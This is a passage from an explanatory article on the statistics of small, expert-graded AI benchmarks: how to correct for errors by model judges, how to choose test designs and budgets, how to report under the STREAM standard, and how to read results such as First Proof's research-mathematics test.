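grades without a judge. In the example with a 5% pass rate, 100 grades are then worth about 129. The next table is for a 50% pass rate, with N = 1,000 and n = 100.

| Judge's error rate | Worth of 100 expert grades, plain correction | Worth of 100 expert grades, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 333 | 369 |
| 10% | 200 | 236 |
| 20% | 111 | 148 |
| 30% | 77 | 117 |

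Arawjo advises designers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which made expert grades worth about 1.5 times as much in the simulations. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify using a judge. Patel and colleagues' judge had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the graders. Using that as a rough estimate of ρ gives a ρ² of 0.29, so 100 expert grades on their 615 questions would be worth about 132 grades without the judge.

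The designer must choose at random which answers the experts grade. If she sends them the clearest answers, the judge will make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. She must also adjust the judge's instructions using a separate set of answers from those used for the correction. Otherwise she will fit the judge to the cases meant to reveal its errors. The judge's errors may favour one system over another, so every system needs its own expert grades. To compare systems on the same problems, the designer should draw problems at random and have the experts grade every system's answer to each one.

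The method can make a large benchmark more trustworthy, but it can't make a set of ten problems informative, because the judge has no answers to mark beyond those the experts graded. It also doesn't correct for problems that leaked or were chosen haphazardly, since the corrected score only estimates how experts would have graded the answers to those same problems.

### Why ten expert grades are too few

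With n = 10 and a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the experts find no mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The correction and the estimated variance of the difference are then both zero, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 points, as it would for a perfect judge. The true standard error is 10.1 points.

If the judge's mistakes all go one way, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the judge passes every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. If a system's true rate is 50%, the judge passes 60% of its answers and misgrades 10% of all answers. When experts check a random sample of ten, there is a 35% chance that they find no mistakes. The designer then reports an interval of about 57% to 63%, which excludes the true rate.

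With 15 expert grades, the chance of seeing no mistake is 21%, and with 30 it is 4%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 grades per system, and the accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. Eyre and Madras found in *Regression for the Mean* (2024) that the method can do worse than expert grades alone when there are very few grades.

Even 30 expert grades may reveal no mistakes if the judge is good. A judge that is wrong 2% of the time has a 55% chance of getting all 30 right. When the grades reveal no mistakes, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers to the expert-graded set, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed, and disclosing them. The two errors cancel out in the estimate but increase its variance. With 30 real grades and 1,000 answers marked by the judge, they raise the reported standard error from 1.6 points to about 4.7.

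Scores with partial credit have a related problem, because the gap between judge and graders can vary widely from answer to answer. The judge's leniency of 6.4 points in Patel and colleagues' benchmark is an average over ten answers. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of that average is 6.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's corrected score would then be 82%, with an interval of roughly 70% to 94%. This interval is more than nine times as wide as the published one and much closer to what the evidence supports.

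*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes another approach, which builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. In its simplest form, if the judge passes a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, a system with true rate θ will get a score of

q = θt + (1 − θ)f, so θ = (q − f)/(t − f).

For the judge that passes every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, a score of 60% corrects to (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%. Measuring t and f once and applying them to later systems is risky, because a stronger system's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would raise f.

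### How much a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if an automated judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half, however much data the judge scores.

The factor of two follows from a short calculation for pass-or-fail grades. With unlimited marks from the judge, 100 expert grades are worth 100/(1 − ρ²). Suppose a system gets 90% of problems right, and the judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. The judge is most useful if its only mistakes are failing right answers. It then fails 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so the 100 grades are worth 180. Whenever such a judge is exactly as accurate as the system, the 100 grades are worth 200 times the system's true rate, which is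 never more than 200.

Most judges will do worse than this. If the same judge makes half of its mistakes by passing wrong answers, ρ² falls to about 0.2, and the 100 expert grades combined with the judge's scores are only as informative as 125 expert grades alone. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the theoretical limit.

A judge more accurate than the system being tested can save more expert grading. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge was right 90% of the time and the system only 50%, so 100 expert grades used with the judge could be as informative as 236 without it. The limit matters most for the newest and strongest systems, which people most want to test, because an evaluator may have no judge more accurate than the system itself.

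An evaluator can sometimes get past the limit by giving the judge information that the system lacked, such as a reference solution. ProofCouncil's critic underrated the gap in one First Proof answer until it had the human proof. But a reference helps less when an answer uses a different approach, and the evaluator needs expert grades to measure how much the judge has improved.

### Choosing informative problems and borrowing from other topics

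*tinyBenchmarks*, from 2024, uses earlier models' results to pick a small number of problems that stand in for a whole benchmark. If earlier models tended to solve or fail a group of 200 problems together, one problem can represent the group and count 200 times. This works as long as the same problems are hard for a new system. A system with unusual strengths may solve the chosen problem but fail many of the others, and its score will then be wrong by an amount that can't be determined from the small set. The chosen problems are also not a random sample, so experts' grades on them don't meet the requirements of prediction-powered inference.

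*Empirical Bayes* methods help when a designer wants a separate score for each topic but has only a few problems in some of them. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the system's score on a topic with a prediction based on its results in other topics. In a simple version, the weight on the topic's own score is

τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

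where σ²/n is the sampling variance of that score, and τ is how far true rates typically lie from the predictions. Suppose the prediction for algebra is 60%, τ is 15 points, and the system solves one of five algebra problems. With the sampling variance computed from the predicted rate, the weight on its own score of 20% is 0.32, and the estimate is 47%. If it had solved 10 of 50, the weight would be 0.82 and the estimate 27%.

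Fogliato and colleagues found that, on several datasets, the combined estimate was more accurate than either number alone and gave narrower intervals than the topic's own score, with coverage close to the nominal rate. The method is less suitable for finding a single unexpected weakness, because it pulls the estimate for an unusual topic towards the others. It also has to estimate τ from the differences between topics, and it can't do this reliably with ten problems from ten fields.

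## Choosing a design and reporting what it shows

Before choosing problems, a designer should write down the claim she hopes to publish. "The system can prove a new theorem in lattice theory" and "the system proves 60% of the lemmas in new papers" need different tests, and the first is far cheaper to test. In its August draft framework, NIST (2026) likewise builds an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

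The table matches five common questions with designs. The sizes are rough, and they assume a random draw of problems and correct grading.

| Question | Design | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system do this at all? | Small expert-graded set, or a verifier program where one exists | One checked success is enough. With 30 problems, a system that succeeds one time in ten will almost certainly show it |
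| How often does it succeed? | Large automated test, with expert grades to correct the scoring | 100 for a margin of 10 points, 400 for 5 points |
| Which of two systems is better? | The same problems for both, graded by experts if the gap is large and by a program if it is small | 10 if one solves nearly all and the other hardly any, 30 for 90% against 50%, 150 for a gap of 10 points |
| Why does it fail? | Close reading by experts, then a larger test that counts the faults | 30 to 40 answers to read, then several hundred to count |
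| Is it below a danger threshold? | Large automated test, with experts trying to get the best out of the system | 300 without a success to put the rate below 1% |

If she can't afford the number of problems in the last column, she should change the claim she reports. Ten problems are too few to show how often a system succeeds, but they may well show that it can succeed. It is harder to show that a system can't succeed, because one that fails all ten may still solve a quarter of such problems.

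The second question also needs a list to draw from. New papers are a convenient source. Jenne and colleagues name two other benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, that use new papers, partly because models are less likely to have seen the answers.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such tests. Under this standard, companies would state which scores would "rule in" a dangerous ability, which would "rule out" one, and whether they set these thresholds before running the test.

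Their invented example is a multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory experiments that go wrong, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower than that very probably lacks expert ability, since the test is likely to be much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger, and the model then needs further tests. Easy tests are therefore useful for showing that a model lacks an ability, while hard tests are useful for showing that it has one.

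The threshold also has to allow for chance. If the test had 48 questions, a model whose true rate was exactly 60% would score below 60% almost half the time. To keep that risk under 5%, the company would have to require a score of 22 or lower, which is 46%. With 1,000 questions, it could accept a score of up to 57%. A company that wants to show a model is safe should compare the threshold with the upper end of the interval, because otherwise a smaller test is more likely to make an unsafe model look safe.

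Even a very low success rate can matter if a malicious user can keep trying. If a system fails all 300 problems in an evaluation, its true success rate may still be 1%, and at that rate someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator should give the system many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt works.

Low scores can also come from refusals. McCaslin and colleagues say companies should ideally test a model both with and without its safeguards, since users may find ways to bypass them. When scores are low, experts are often more useful for improving the prompts and tools than for grading hundreds of failures.

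### How to spend 200 expert grades

Suppose a designer can pay for 200 grades, each a pass-or-fail verdict from one expert on one answer. She is testing one system, which solves about half the problems on her list. Experts misjudge one answer in 20, and they are as likely to pass a wrong answer as to fail a right one. The third design below also uses a model judge to mark 1,000 answers and applies the weighted form of the correction for the judge's errors.

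| Design | 95% margin on the success rate | What else it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 problems, two graders each | 9.3 points | How often experts disagree |
| 200 problems, one grader each | 6.9 points | Nothing about the graders |
| 40 answers read closely, 160 grades to correct the judge | 5.3 points if the judge and the experts disagree on 10% of answers, 6.5 at 20%, 7.2 at 30% | Most kinds of fault that occur in at least 7% of answers |

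With the first design, she could report that the system solves between 41% and 59% of the problems on the list, and that two experts give the same verdict on about nine answers in ten. The second narrows the range to between 43% and 57%, but readers have to trust that the graders are accurate. The third could narrow it to between 45% and 55%, and she could also describe how the system goes wrong.

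The second design is riskiest when a system fails most problems, because the graders then wrongly pass far more answers than they wrongly fail, and the results would not show it. Two graders marking each answer would disagree on 9.5% of answers. If their mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, that disagreement indicates an error rate of about 5% each, which the designer can use to correct the score.

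She can get much of both benefits by using 160 problems and having a second expert grade 40 of them, chosen at random. The margin is 7.7 points, less than a point wider than with 200 problems. The 40 pairs of verdicts give a rough measure of agreement. If the experts agree on 36 of the 40, the interval for their agreement rate is 77% to 96%. This design is the best default when she has no usable judge.

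The third design beats 200 single grades only if the judge disagrees with the experts on fewer than about a quarter of the answers. It also needs 1,000 problems, which rules it out for unpublished research mathematics. Reading closely takes longer than giving a verdict, and if each of the 40 reports takes twice as long, the design takes as much expert time as 240 single grades. But if the 40 answers are a random draw and she doesn't use them to adjust the judge, she can add the verdicts on them to the correction, which cuts the margin from 5.3 points to 4.8.

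Comparing two systems takes twice as many grades as evaluating one. If the systems differ on one problem in five, grading 100 problems with one grader per answer gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12 points. With two graders per answer, the same budget covers only 50 problems, and the gap must be 16 points for the same chance of detection.

### Reading first, counting afterwards

A designer who doesn't yet know what to count can work in two stages. In the first, experts read a few dozen answers and note every kind of fault they find. In the second, she builds a larger test around one or two of those faults, with new problems and a fixed definition of each fault.

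First Proof's second batch could be used for such a test, since four of its ten problems have a yes-or-no answer. Abouzaid and colleagues report that Momus, the Princeton harness, tried to prove the wrong answer on two of them, Problems 1 and 8. The referees reported no such mistake by the other three systems. This could mean that Momus commits to an answer too early, but random guessing would also get two of four wrong on average, and faulty calls had corrupted parts of Momus's run.

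To measure how often Momus misjudges whether a statement is true, a designer could collect 200 statements from new papers, half of them proved and half refuted, repair the software, and ask each system only which statements are true. A program can mark the answers, and the margin of error on each system's error rate would be at most 7 percentage points. The first stage needed experts in computability theory and matroids, but this second stage needs hardly any expert time because the question is so narrow. It would not show whether these misjudgments cause Momus's failed proofs.

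Experts still have to check for some faults in the second stage, but checking whether five cited papers contain the claimed results takes much less time than refereeing a whole proof, so the same budget covers more answers. Many answers are needed to measure how common a fault is. If a fault appears in four of 40 answers, its true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 23%, and measuring a rate near 10% to within 3 points takes about 380 answers.

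The answers that suggested a hypothesis can't confirm it, because the pattern stood out to the reader partly by chance. Suppose a system has 20 unrelated kinds of fault, each present in exactly 10% of its answers. In a sample of 40 answers, a typical fault will appear about four times, but the most frequent of the 20 will appear about eight times on average. A reader will notice that one and may report a rate of 20%, double the true rate. Any test on the same 40 answers will include the same chance excess. In 40 new answers, that fault will appear about four times on average, because the reader didn't choose it for being common there.

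If all the answers already exist, the designer can pick half the problems at random and set aside their answers before anyone starts reading. All answers to the same problem should stay together. Otherwise, a badly worded problem that causes the same fault in every system could produce that fault in both halves, and the second half would seem to confirm a finding from the first.

### What to report

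STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, and McCaslin and colleagues revised it after consulting 23 outside experts. A reader gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The total measures only how well a company describes its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks. Most of the criteria also suit expert-graded tests in other subjects.

**Counts.** The report should give "9 of 10" before "90%" so that readers can see how much one more failure would have changed the result. STREAM asks for the number of questions and, if the company used only part of a longer test, how it chose that part. The report should also say how many answers were dropped later. In another of STREAM's invented examples, the graders exclude 7% of responses because they can't agree on them. If 60% of the rest pass, the pass rate for all responses is between 56% and 63%,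 depending on how many of the excluded ones should have passed.

**Selection.** STREAM's checklist has no separate item on how the designers found the original questions. A report on a small test should include this next to the score, along with the number of candidate questions and the reasons for dropping any.

A report should state the assumption behind any interval it gives, for example "60% to 98%, if these ten problems were a random draw from the 60 on our list". If the designer did not draw the problems at random, she should say so and present the interval only as the error that would come from having so few problems. STREAM also calls for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, but First Proof's June report gives only the number of runs. For large tests, NIST recommends statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. It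 tried them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

**Graders.** Readers need to know who the graders were, how the evaluator recruited them, how many read each answer, whether they knew which system wrote it and how they settled disagreements. STREAM also calls for an agreement statistic. If a test has too few questions for one, as with a test of ten problems, the evaluator can say so and describe the disagreements instead.

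**Model judges.** STREAM's example of a good answer reports that three experts graded a random 192 of 1,920 responses and that their grades correlated with the judge's at about 0.8. This correlation is useful, but it would be the same if the judge gave every answer ten extra points. The evaluator should also report the average gap between the judge's grades and the experts', and the score corrected for that gap.

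**Outputs.** First Proof can publish every answer, report and log, but a company that tests for knowledge of weapons can't. STREAM calls for the company to publish at least one example question and answer, with dangerous details removed, and to say whether the example is typical. The company can show the sensitive details it leaves out to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen.

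Official guidance from 2026 is mostly about automated tests. NIST sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government institutes that includes the UK AI Security Institute, does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. Designers of small tests most need help with these two tasks. McCaslin and colleagues credit the UK institute with earlier guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

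### The "C–" headline

In June 2026, Scientific American reported the results of First Proof's second batch under the headline "AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet". On a common American scale, a C– is 70%, which fits the seven problems that at least one of the four systems solved. The highest-scoring single system received six passing verdicts, which would be a D–.

A pooled count also grows with the number of entrants. If four systems each solved half of all problems, and their successes were unrelated, about 94% of the problems would be solved by at least one of them. That figure would overstate how well any single system performed.

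A letter grade suggests a comparison with students who sat the same exam, but no humans took this test. Nature reported that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians", but the organisers had accepted only problems that mathematicians had already solved, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten. Nobody has measured how the contributors would do on each other's problems in 24 hours.

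The article itself is more careful than its headline. It gives the best system "six or seven" and explains that some answers fell at the edge of the pass mark. A headline and summary that the data support would be:

> **Best of four AI systems solves six of ten research problems in mathematics**
>
> Mathematicians chose the problems from their own unpublished work. Referees passed six answers from the highest-scoring system, four of them subject to minor revisions. A technical fault prevented that system from answering one problem. Together, the four systems solved seven problems.

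### When a small and a large test disagree

In October, First Proof said that the gap between open-weight and closed systems in research mathematics was "substantially wider than the roughly four-month lag" that Epoch AI had measured. Epoch AI had found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. First Proof had one open-weight entrant, Humanize, which solved none of the ten problems.

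If two tests measure the same thing, the larger one should largely determine the estimate. When a system solves 700 of 1,000 problems on one test and 4 of 10 on another, and both sets come from the same list and are graded the same way, the best estimate is 704 of 1,010, or 69.7%, close to the 70% from the larger test alone. If the tests measure different things, neither result can be used to correct the other, and a reader should rely on the test closer to her question.

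To find out which case applies, she can compare the problems, the grading, the systems and their tools, the dates and the quantity reported. Using the same problems is not enough. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports results for its own harness, Ansatz, on First Proof's third batch, but a language model graded them by checking them against the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. Those grades aren't comparable with the referees' scores. When the grading differs, experts can mark a random sample of answers from the large test. If their verdicts match the program's, the disagreement probably comes from the problems or the systems.

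First Proof and Epoch AI differ on almost every point, most obviously in the type of work they test. Even among larger tests, the lag varies with the type of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. A longer lag in research mathematics would not be surprising or contradict an average over many benchmarks.

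The systems also had different tools. According to *Continual Graph Memory*, GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web during First Proof's test, but the two lowest scorers, Siege and Humanize, could not. Five systems are too few to separate the effect of web search from the effect of the models, but the difference in access makes it harder to attribute Humanize's low score to open weights alone. First Proof warns that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

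Finally, a score of zero can't be converted into a lag in months. The lag is the time since closed models were at the same level, but Humanize's zero matches every older model that would also have failed all ten problems, and nobody knows which models those are. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, solved five of June's ten problems. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for five against none, which is weak evidence that the lag was more than five months by October. But October's problems allowed longer proofs and may have been harder.

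First Proof's reviewers provide another hint, since they judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would mean a lag of about ten months, but it is an overall impression, and GPT 5.2 Pro was not among the five systems in the published results. A proper measurement would run a series of older closed models on October's problems, with the same harness and tools as Kimi K3, and find the newest one that Kimi K3 can match. It would need problems that some of the older models can solve. Until then, the data support this much:

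In October 2026, Humanize solved none of ten research problems chosen by First Proof. Humanize is a harness that ran the open-weight model Kimi K3 without web search. Four systems built on closed models, three of them with web search, each solved between three and nine. Reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, a closed model from December 2025. The test included no other open-weight system and did not measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.
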